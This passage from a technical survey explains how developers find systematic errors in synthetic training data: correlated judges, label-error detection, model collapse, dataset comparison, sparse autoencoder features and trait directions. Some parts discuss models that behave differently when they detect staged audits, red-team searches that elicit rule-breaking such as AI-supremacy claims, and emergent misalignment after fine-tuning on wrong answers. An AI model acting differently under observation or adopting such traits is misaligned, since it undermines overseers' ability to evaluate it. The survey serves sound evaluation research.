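| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the first row all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the reference labels may explain some of this, since accurate judges will all appear to err where a label is wrong. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among the ten open-weight judges, but wrong labels would account for a larger share of the apparent errors of judges that are right 92% of the time.

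On a second dataset, about safety, the same three judges averaged 71% individually, but their majority vote scored only 68%. Adding the weaker models brought in more independent information, and the larger group had the best majority vote on the safety data. On RewardBench, the larger group did worse than the three strongest judges alone.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. But among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models.

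A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested specialised decision models, which are cheaper and faster than language models for scoring text against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training and conventions missing from the criteria, but its data don't show which are responsible. If missing conventions are the cause, a clearer specification would help more than another judge.

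Self-preference, a separate problem, occurs when a judge scores text from its own model too generously. Error correlations don't measure it, because two judges can make the same mistake about text that neither wrote. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a news dataset, had it summarise all the articles, and kept the summaries to which a model assigned the highest probability. When Llama 2 selected from its own summaries, a student trained on the selection outperformed the generator. When Llama 3 selected, the result was about as good as random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries. The team suggests that Llama 2 favoured examples that were easy to learn. So a stronger or different model isn't necessarily a better filter, at least when it selects by probability rather than by written criteria.

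### Labels that a classifier disputes

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find wrong labels without a judge or any verified labels. It works when every item has one label from a fixed set, such as "correct" and "faulty". The developer trains a classifier on three quarters of the data, uses it to predict labels for the remaining quarter, and repeats this for each quarter, so that every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

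The method then sets a threshold for each label *j*, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives to *j* across the set *X*<sub>j</sub> of items labelled *j*:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j\mid x)$$

An item counts as probably belonging to label *j* if its predicted probability for *j* reaches the threshold for that label. If several labels qualify, the method chooses the most probable one, and if none does, it leaves the item out of the count. Using a separate threshold for each label keeps the method from counting too many items under a label about which the classifier is always overconfident.

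For 10,000 grammar items, half with each label, the resulting table might look like this:

| Given label | Probably correct | Probably faulty | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Faulty | 40 | 3,960 | 1,000 |

The method scales each row up to its full 5,000 items, which gives an estimated 500 faulty sentences labelled "correct" and 50 correct sentences labelled "faulty". This imbalance suggests a systematic error, and the developer can start by reading the 400. Northcutt and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

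The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the researchers flipped labels at random at rates that depended only on the class, so the assumption held. In those tests, the method led to more accurate classifiers than seven competing approaches did.

A generator's errors often violate the assumption. If every comma splice has the label "correct", the classifier learns that from three quarters of the data and predicts "correct" for the comma splices in the remaining quarter, so the table shows no problem. If only one comma splice in five has the wrong label, the classifier should learn the majority label and predict it for the exceptions too, which exposes them. Confident learning is therefore better at finding wrong labels among mostly correct ones than at finding a topic whose labels are all wrong.

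### How a model learns each example

Lago and colleagues follow a classifier through training instead of looking only at its final predictions. At each of *T* steps they record the probability *p*<sub>t</sub> that it gives to an item's own label, and from these they calculate

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \text{variability}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\text{confidence})^2}$$

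A third measure, correctness, is the share of steps at which the classifier ranked the item's label first. Items with low variability are easy if their confidence is high and hard if it is low. Items with high variability are ambiguous.

The team used six open-weight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters to generate datasets for rating sentiment, labelling emotions and the two kinds of grammatical annotation. Each model received four prompts, ranging from a bare instruction to a request for ambiguous examples. The team compared the results with human-made datasets of the same size.

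Data from Gemma 3 27B resembled the human data for sentiment and word categories, but its emotion data had no hard examples and its sentence trees had no easy ones. The choice of prompt made no consistent difference, so asking for ambiguous examples didn't reliably produce them. For sentiment, the difficulty of synthetic examples varied more between the classifiers trained on them than the difficulty of human-written examples did.

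The researchers then trained classifiers on selected thirds of each dataset. With sentiment data from Gemma 3 12B, the third with the highest confidence gave an accuracy of 19.9%, about the same as guessing among five ratings. The same selection from human data gave 56.5%. For Gemma's data, the third with the highest correctness gave 42.4%, better than the 38.3% from the full set. For Qwen's data, however, that selection gave 35.5%, worse than the 40.4% from the full set.

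These experiments compare datasets and choose subsets, so they don't establish how well the measures find errors. A consistent error should be easy to learn because every similar item repeats it, so it would look like good data. Discarding the hard items would remove some isolated mistakes and unusual but correct examples, but it would keep the systematic errors.

### When filtering prevents model collapse

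Theory gives a condition under which an imperfect filter is good enough to prevent model collapse. Feng and colleagues consider items with two possible labels, where the generator's label is wrong with probability *p*. The filter keeps a correctly labelled item with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, which means

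$$p<p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

For a simple linear classifier with unlimited data, the student is 100% accurate if *p* is below this breakdown point and 0% accurate if *p* is above it. The breakdown point is 50% with no filter and 100% with a filter that rejects every wrong label. The proof also assumes that the filter decides on each item independently of the others.

In the filter example, φ is 0.9 and ψ, averaged over both faults, is 0.375. If the items had two possible labels, the breakdown point would be about 71%. The actual error rate is 20%, so the theorem predicts a perfect student. But the theorem pools all the errors. If fault B is confined to one topic and affects every item in it, the student will learn that topic wrong regardless of the average error rate. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*,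 arguing that treating synthetic data as true labels with added noise ignores how a real generator's output depends on the input.

Feng and colleagues tested the prediction on the eigenvalue task. Without a filter, a student trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 real ones. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. Students began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, equivalent to a filter that keeps all the right answers and about half the wrong ones. However, the imperfect filters let wrong answers through at random, so the experiment is weak evidence about a judge that always misses the same fault.

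Yi and colleagues study a verifier with a consistent bias. Their model estimates the coefficients of a linear equation from real data, generates new data from its estimate, and retrains on whatever the verifier accepts. The verifier uses its own coefficients and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what they predict. Filtering can help at first because it reduces random variation. Over many rounds, though, the estimate converges on the verifier's coefficients, whether or not they are right. A stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. The proof relies on a fixed, simplified set of inputs, but the team found similar behaviour in an image generator and a small language model. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) raises the same concern about organisations that can check synthetic data only against small datasets of their own, since the data they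 select will reflect the limited coverage of those datasets.

Even an exact verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) also uses linear regression, with a verifier that measures every error perfectly and accepts those below a threshold. When retraining updated only some of the coefficients, tightening the threshold first reduced the student's error and then increased it, partly because fewer examples remained. A moderate amount of randomness in the generated answers also helped. When the generator's error is large compared with that randomness, the accepted examples tend to be those the generator already gets right, so the student has less to learn from them. In the grammar dataset, an exact verifier would reject every wrongly labelled comma splice, so if the generator never labels one correctly, the student would see no comma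 splices.

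## Finding patterns across a whole dataset

Some faults are visible only across many items. A single reason in the grammar dataset can open with "Remember that" without being faulty, but if 9% of the reasons do, the student will probably pick up the habit. A judge that reads one item at a time can't catch this. To find such faults, a developer has to measure how often a pattern occurs and compare that with how often it should occur.

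### Choosing a reference set

The result depends heavily on the reference set, meaning whatever the developer compares the data with. Here the same 9% leads to four different conclusions:

| Compared with | Share opening with "Remember that" | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons written by people | 3% | The generator overuses the phrase |
| An earlier batch | 9% | The last prompt edit made no difference to it |
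| Another generator | 8% | The phrase is normal |
| Target in the specification | none set | None |

Comparing generated text with text written by people can expose any habit of the generator that those people don't share, but the human text has peculiarities of its own. For example, if the human-written reasons come from a website for schoolteachers, the generator will seem to use too little classroom vocabulary, even if the developer never wanted any.

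Comparing batches generated before and after a prompt edit shows what the edit changed, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. This is the easiest way to catch a substitute for a banned phrase. If the edit bans "This sentence is incorrect because" and the model switches to "The error here is", counting every opening in both batches will show the switch. The comparison won't reveal a habit that the edit didn't affect, because the habit is equally common in both batches.

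Comparing the dataset with output from a second generator helps separate one model's quirks from those of language models in general, but it is a poor guide to what the data should look like, because models can share the same quirks. For example, a dataset that repeatedly compares time to a river would look ordinary beside the output of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Comparing a dataset with a target proportion doesn't require a second dataset. If the specification requires half of 2,000 sentences to be faulty and 58% are, the 8-point gap is about seven times the standard error of 1.1 points. Of the four comparisons, only this one tests directly for departures from the specification, but it can't check properties that nobody thought to specify.

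Comparing a dataset with a reference set can't reveal a fault that is equally common in both. If comma splices are labeled "correct" equally often in the two sets, the comparison will show no difference, however common the mistake is. Using two dissimilar reference sets helps, because fewer faults will be equally common in all three sets.

### Counting words, openings and attributes

The simplest method is to list every word, short phrase and opening in the two sets, work out the share of items in each set that contain it, and sort by the difference. Counting items is better than counting occurrences, because otherwise one item that repeats a phrase thirty times can put that phrase at the top of the list.

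Word counts are exact and take little compute, but a person still has to interpret the list, as Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. If a fault can be worded in many ways, word counts also divide it among separate entries. A developer can count broader attributes instead. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares human and machine text on attributes such as formal language, neutral tone and technical references. A judge or classifier has to label the items for each attribute, which introduces labeling errors.

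No list of attributes is complete, and people disagree about which ones matter. One participant in the user study in *Beyond One Output* (2026) described stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked whether they counted as similar. Comparing only the plots would miss the repetition that counting names would reveal.

Suppose the developer has 2,000 synthetic reasons and 2,000 human ones, and "Remember that" opens 180 of the first and 60 of the second. The usual test divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error, using the pooled share of 6%:

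$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}=\frac{0.09-0.03}{\sqrt{0.06\times0.94\times\frac{2}{2000}}}\approx 8.0$$

For a single pattern chosen in advance, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A developer who tests 500 patterns at that level should expect about 25 to pass by chance even if the two sets don't differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.01% for each and raises the threshold to about 3.9, which "Remember that" still passes easily.

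Even with the correction, a pattern that appears in 3% of the reference set needs to appear in only about 5.5% of the synthetic set to pass. Rare faults are harder to detect. One that affects 0.5% of synthetic items and no reference items gives a *z* of only about 3.2 with 2,000 items in each set, but about 10 with 20,000. Counting takes little compute, so the developer can usually use the larger sample.

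The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which generated items often aren't. If both sets came in groups of ten, and each group had the phrase in all of its items or none, 2,000 items would carry only as much information as 200 independent ones. The *z* for "Remember that" would then fall to about 2.5, below the corrected threshold. The analysis should therefore group items that share a scenario or a context.

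### Proposing differences in plain language

Counting finds only the patterns already on the list. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the list. Their system showed GPT-3 five samples from each of two sets and prompted it to complete a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. A second model, the verifier, then took pairs of texts, one from each set, and judged whether the description fitted one better than the other. The system ranked 60 candidate descriptions by how often they held on 400 such pairs and returned the best five.

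Five samples from each set are very few, and many texts in one set could easily have come from the other. The team therefore trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and filled many of the prompts with the samples it classified most confidently.

The system was tested on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class. For 76% of the tasks, at least one of the system's five descriptions matched or came close to a human one. A smaller GPT-3 without additional training or a verifier did this for only 7% of the tasks.

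The system also rediscovered accidental links between surface features and labels. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "not" and "never" are more common in pairs labeled "contradiction". The system found this by comparing those pairs with the rest of the dataset, which required no outside data. A developer can likewise compare the faulty and correct sentences in the grammar dataset to find out whether the faulty ones are chattier.

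Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a statement of what the user wants to know, such as how two groups of airline passengers differ in their complaints. They also split each dataset in half. The system saw only the exploration half, and the researchers kept the other half for checking the results. The measure for a description *h* is the difference between the average ratings in the two sets, where *T(h, x)* is how certain a reader is that *h* is true of text *x*:

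$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[T(h,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

Checking candidate answers mattered more than proposing inventive ones. On artificial datasets with a known difference, the system with GPT-4 as proposer found the right answer 27% of the time when it returned the highest-scoring candidate, and 8% when it returned a random one. Both figures are low, partly because the team had planted a second, more obvious difference as a distraction. The models are also several generations old.

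The automatic scores were inflated. A language model estimated that "mentions lack of legroom" was 38 percentage points more common in reviews of a budget airline than in reviews of its parent company. Human raters put the difference at 16 points, using the half of the data that had not been used to propose the description. The model's estimate was higher than the human one for all five findings that the paper discusses in detail. Some of the gap must come from the model's judgment, and some probably comes from scoring a description on the same half of the data that suggested it. A developer should therefore use one half of the synthetic data to propose patterns and the other half to measure them.

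Of 3,296 findings, the team could afford to have people check 21, at a cost of about $1,500. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient than Bonferroni. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the first *k* findings. Here *q* is the average share of false findings the user will tolerate among those accepted, which the team set at 10%. Thirteen of the 21 passed. This result can't be used to estimate how many of the 3,296 were sound, because the researchers had picked the 21 partly for their chance of passing. The lenient procedure seems the better choice for dataset repair, since a false lead wastes only the time it takes to read some examples before editing the prompt.

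Such systems tend to return the same finding in several wordings. *Goal Driven Discovery* reports one description about rude and unprofessional staff and another about rude and unhelpful staff. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) addresses this repetition more systematically. Once its agent confirms a hypothesis about what predicts an outcome, the system subtracts that effect from the outcome, and the agent looks for patterns in what remains. For example, if order numbers explain much of the difference between real and synthetic complaints, the next search would start from the difference they leave unexplained.

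### Describing clusters of errors

Another approach is to group similar items first and then ask what each group has in common. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, used it to describe the systematic errors of text classifiers, in four steps:

1. Convert each item in a labelled validation set into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merge nearby items into clusters. Keep the clusters where the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate.
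2. Ask a language model what the items in each cluster have in common.
3. Have a second model check which items fit the description, inside and outside the cluster. The first model revises the description until it fits more than 80% of the items inside and less than 20% of those outside, or until five rounds have passed.
4. Generate new training examples from the description and retrain the classifier.

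One cluster of news stories covered the regulation of internet telephony, publicly funded broadband and a law against child pornography. The cluster's first description was about legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology. The revised description specified that the articles debate these issues.

The table gives the accuracy of a small classifier after retraining on 1,000 extra examples, averaged over five runs:

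| Source of the new examples | Question types | News topics | Sentiment of COVID tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Items in the cluster | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| First description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| Revised description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

Only the news result was clearly better than the alternatives. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-3.5, the revised version led by only 0.4 points on news and was 1.5 points worse on question types, so a stronger model may need less revision. The descriptions helped people judge whether new items belonged to an error-prone cluster. In a study with 24 participants, those who read a description were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only examples.

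The limits of 80% inside the cluster and 20% outside it are loose when the cluster is small. In a dataset of 10,000 items, a description at both limits would fit 160 items in a cluster of 200 and 1,960 items elsewhere, so more than nine out of ten matches would be outside the cluster. A developer who wants to delete or rewrite matching items needs a much stricter limit on matches outside the cluster.

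To use the method on generated training data, the developer needs to know which items are wrong, at least in a sample. Suppose people check 500 random items from a dataset in which 5% of items are wrong overall, but every item on one of its 50 equally sized topics is wrong. About ten of the 500 will be on that topic. Those ten could pass for isolated mistakes when they are scattered through the sample, but if they are grouped into their own cluster, its error rate is 100%. If a judge with the same blind spot as the generator checks the items instead, the cluster will appear to have no errors.

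Ordinary embeddings mostly capture the subject of a text, so clustering them groups texts mostly by topic. The clusters are useful for finding an error confined to one topic, but much less useful for finding a habit of style that appears in every topic.

### Sparse autoencoder features as searchable attributes

A sparse autoencoder turns a text into a long list of attributes, some of which concern style or structure. It starts from the numbers that a neural network computes for the text, written as **x**, and converts them into a longer list **a**, from which it has to reconstruct the original:

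$$\mathbf a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf a+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping nearly all entries of **a** at zero. As a result, each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. A language model names each feature based on texts that activate it and texts that don't.

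HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, trains its autoencoder on embeddings of the dataset itself. A regression that penalises each additional feature then selects the features that best predict an outcome, and a language model describes them. The team applied the method to clicks on headlines, the party of congressional speakers and restaurant ratings. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three other methods tested. For a synthetic dataset, the outcome would be whether an item is synthetic or real.

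A good feature is of little use if its description is wrong. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature. For "Remember that", with equal numbers of real and synthetic items, 75% of the reasons with the phrase are synthetic and about 48% of those without it are, so *S* is about 0.27. Replacing the feature *Z* with its description *Ẑ* changes *S* by at most

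$$\delta=\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0))}$$

If the description matches the feature with 90% precision and recall, δ is about 0.11, and the description still has a score of at least 0.16.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing autoencoder trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B. It has about 61,500 features with descriptions. The method runs each document through Llama and records the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the document. To compare two datasets, it calculates the share of documents in each that have a given feature, then subtracts one share from the other. Even with a Bonferroni correction for testing that many features, a difference needs a *z* of only about 4.9 to be significant.

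When the researchers used the features to compare Grok 4's answers with those of nine other models, they found signs that Grok clarifies ambiguous questions more often, and a judge model measured a difference of 20 points. On average, the differences found this way were larger than those proposed by a language model reading the answers, and the search cost between a half and an eighth as much. The saving grows with the number of comparisons, because each document is read only once.

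The same features can reveal which attributes occur together. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of features by

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always appear together. They keep pairs with a high score whose descriptions differ in meaning, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". To test this, they hid ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the planted combinations. A language model reading all 1,000 texts found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

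A high cut-off on this score works better for rare pairs than for common labels. If 30% of the grammar sentences are chatty and all of those are faulty, the student can learn that chatty sentences are always faulty. But if half of all the sentences are faulty, the score is only 0.58, below the 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues give as an example cut-off. Comparing faulty sentences with correct ones directly would reveal the link immediately.

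Their most relevant result concerns the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3 from Llama 3.1 8B. In 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the response. This was because a formatting instruction in the generation prompt had led to answers to mathematical problems ending with "I hope it is correct". The researchers then gave Tulu 3 new prompts and found that it had learned the sentence. Problems with several parts and a named character were the most likely to trigger it, and some programming questions of that form also did. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different fine-tune of the same base model, never produced it. A language model searching the same data for correlations had missed this one.

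This is among the strongest published evidence because it traces one pattern from the generation prompt through the data to the student model. But it is a single case, and counting common phrases would also have found the sentence, though perhaps not the kinds of prompt that trigger it.

Features can also serve as search terms. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", searching with ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while searching by features returned one that repeated itself. In tests on six collections, searching by features generally matched or beat the alternatives, and combining it with ordinary embeddings worked best.

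The main weakness is that a sparse autoencoder can't reveal a fault it has no feature for. The one Jiang and colleagues used was trained on chat conversations, and its makers had removed many features for harmful content, so it may have no feature for an error in legal citations. Some feature descriptions are also indirect. When the planted difference was an organised tone, one of the top features was described as "Q/A transition points in educational content". Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. That suggests using them to discover a phrase such as "I hope it is correct", then counting it with a plain text search.

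Learning features from the data being tested carries the same risk as proposing hypotheses from it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids this by taking features from an autoencoder trained on an outside corpus and formally testing all of them, so the data can't influence which features are tested.

### Telling synthetic text from real text

A developer can also train a classifier to separate synthetic from real items, without looking for individual patterns. When it is tested on equal numbers of new synthetic and real items, 50% accuracy means it has found no usable difference. High accuracy means there is a difference, but it could be as trivial as a double space after each full stop.

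Low classifier accuracy is only weak evidence that the synthetic data has no systematic patterns. A classifier that relied only on "Remember that" would correctly label 9% of the synthetic items and 97% of the real ones, or 53% overall. So even when a pattern has a *z* of 8, a classifier that relies on it can be only slightly more accurate than chance.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a language model instead of a trained classifier, and applied it to audit transcripts rather than training data. Petri, an automated auditor, stages conversations to test how a model behaves, but the model may behave differently if it detects the staging. The language model acted as a judge, comparing one audit transcript with one real transcript and picking the more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in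 which the judge picked the audit transcript, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart.

Petri's audits of cheating on programming tasks won 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the average win rate over 50 audits rose to 32.8%. The judge's written reasoning also showed which flaws had made the audits recognizable. After the change, it included the criticism "too clean" much less often, but mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Flaws like these are worth checking with the counting tests above.

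Improving individual parts may not improve the whole, though. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a tool for writing realistic prompts improved the first user message without improving whole transcripts.

The win rate also depends on the real transcripts. Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 in each reference set, and one set came entirely from the first author's programming sessions. When they compared real transcripts with each other, the judge tended to mistake harmful requests for tests. In a variant where the judge picked one audit out of many real conversations, it cited the audit's greater length in its reasoning, but that difference came more from which conversations were chosen than from any fault in the audit. Judges can also favour whichever text comes first or second, so they need to see each pair in both orders.

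### Differences that are not faults

Many real differences are intentional. Half the sentences in the grammar dataset contain a mistake because the specification requires it, and any comparison with published prose will rank those mistakes as the largest difference. A classifier would also use them to separate the two sets easily, and editing the data until the classifier failed would ruin the dataset by removing the mistakes.

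Other differences are by-products of a separate fault. Suppose that people and the generator both open 12% of their reasons about verb forms with "Remember that", and 2% of their reasons about anything else. If verb forms make up 70% of the synthetic items and 10% of the human ones, the phrase will open 9% of the synthetic reasons and 3% of the human ones. The difference has a *z* of 8, yet the generator uses the phrase no more often than people do for the same kind of mistake. Banning the phrase would not fix the real fault, which is the excess of verb-form mistakes.

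Comparing similar items exposes this. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) makes this comparison when selecting sparse autoencoder features, using a regression that accounts for variables the researcher names in advance. For generated data, the slots in the prompt are obvious choices for these variables, since the developer already knows their values for every synthetic item. The reference items need labels for the same variables, and assigning them may require a judge or some manual reading.

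The same step can uncover errors that cancel out in the total. If the generator uses contractions too often in formal emails and too rarely in text messages, the overall rate may match the reference set even though the rate is wrong in both kinds of message.

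## Finding errors through the model trained on the data

A dataset can pass every check on its text and still teach the student something its developer didn't want, as Google DeepMind's examples of clarifying questions did. A developer can find such faults by training a model on the data, then testing the model's behaviour or measuring what changed inside it.

### Training a test student

A test student is a small or briefly trained model used only to show what a model learns from the data. The developer fine-tunes it on a sample of the data, then fine-tunes a control from the same starting model on comparable data without the suspected fault. Both models answer the same new questions.

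Suppose that in the grammar dataset every chatty sentence is faulty and every formal one is correct. The test needs sentences in which tone and correctness vary independently, and might give these results:

| Test sentences | Test student answers "faulty" | Control answers "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty and faulty | 97% | 90% |
| Formal and correct | 6% | 8% |
| Chatty and correct | 62% | 9% |
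| Formal and faulty | 55% | 89% |

The student is right about 71% of the time across the four groups. On sentences held out from the original dataset, which come only from the first two groups, it would be right 95.5% of the time and look better than the control. A test set from the same generator has the same accidental link as the training data, so the developer has to write the other two groups.

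The control matters because any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how likely models were to name particular animals while they trained on data with no intended preference. The probabilities still changed, in no consistent direction, and they fluctuated more for animals that started out more probable (the correlation was 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another). A developer who compared the test student only with the untrained model might blame the data for these changes.

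The test questions should also go well beyond the subject of the data. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had a model write wrong answers to school mathematics problems and then rewrite them to be more wrong. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. On unrelated open-ended questions, the share of answers that an automatic classifier counted as misaligned rose from 4% for the mildest level to over 60% for the worst. General capability hardly changed. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the misalignment, which was the larger problem, though few generators would produce answers as bad as the worst level by accident.

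It isn't clear how small a test student can be. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, which suggests this effect, at least, isn't limited to one model size. A small student might still fail to learn a subtler pattern that the full-sized one would pick up.

### Searching for questions that expose a fault

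A fixed list of test questions covers only the faults that someone thought of. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search automatically for categories of query that lead a model to break a written rule. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Earlier automatic searches looked for individual prompts and often found odd strings that no user would type. A category covers many ordinary queries, so if the model fails on most of them, real users will probably run into the fault.

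The team started from 1.4 million public user queries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each one in ten sentences about its content, tone, style and format. The team used these descriptions to train one 8-billion-parameter model to write realistic categories and another to write realistic queries for a given category. A separate reward model for each rule scores how badly a response breaks that rule. A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

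Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of searching. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer toward higher-scoring categories, while the query writer stays fixed so that its queries remain natural. The second keeps the five worst query-response pairs found so far and has a strong language model describe what the queries have in common. The method then generates new queries from parts of that description, along with some from random categories, and repeats. Using parts of the description helps isolate the attributes that cause the failure.

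With a budget of 102,400 queries, both searches beat random sampling in every setting. For a rule against advocating AI supremacy, the best category that random sampling found for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.9, while the best categories from the two searches averaged 11.7 and 10.9. The scores have no natural unit, so they can only rank categories under the same rule. The second search usually needed fewer queries, and the first often ended with a slightly higher score.

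Some of the failures seem to come from training data. When asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology, Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would rule humanity. Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. In a post about the work, Rahn and colleagues suspect that models learn such accidental links from training on separate datasets. A set of first-person essays could plausibly produce the second failure, but nobody has traced it to its source.

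These experiments used finished models. To test a dataset, a developer could run the search on the test student and then test the control on the categories it finds. If the control fails on them too, the fault probably came from the starting model. Someone should also read the responses, because a search that maximises a learned score will find responses the score misjudged as well as real faults. The method also needs a rule for each fault, so it would miss a verbal habit that breaks no rule.

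### Trait directions

A developer can also look for a trait inside the model, without waiting for a question that brings it out. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the main method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It relies on the finding that traits such as flattery correspond roughly to directions in a model's activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer while processing text. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract a direction:

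1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and instructions that suppress it. Their experiments combine 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction.
2. Have the model answer the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and keep only answers that pass on both.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the words of each remaining answer, then average over the answers in each group.
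5. Subtract the second group's average from the first's.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, writes the result for layer ℓ as

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h_\ell(x)$$

where *D*<sup>+</sup> and *D*<sup>−</sup> are the answers with and without the trait, and *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*) is the average activation for answer *x*. To check the direction, researchers add a multiple of it to the model's activations while it writes. If the direction is right, the trait becomes stronger.

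The projection of an answer is the length of its average activation along this direction. A high average projection doesn't prove that a dataset teaches flattery, since its users may simply ask for praise that the student would have given anyway. The projection difference removes this effect by comparing each training response *y*<sub>i</sub> with the response *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> that the model itself gives to the same prompt *x*<sub>i</sub>:

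$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h_\ell(x_i,y_i)-h_\ell(x_i,\hat y_i)\bigr]\cdot\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

Suppose the training responses in one dataset have an average projection of 4.0 and the model's own responses have 3.6. For another dataset, the figures are 2.5 and 1.0. The first dataset contains more flattery, but the second should change the student more, because its projection difference is 1.5 instead of 0.4. Calculating this difference requires no training, but the model must answer all the prompts or a sample of them.

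*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between the projections of training data and later changes in behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got a similar result with their wrong answers. In mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, the data's projections onto dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose as the answers became more wrong.

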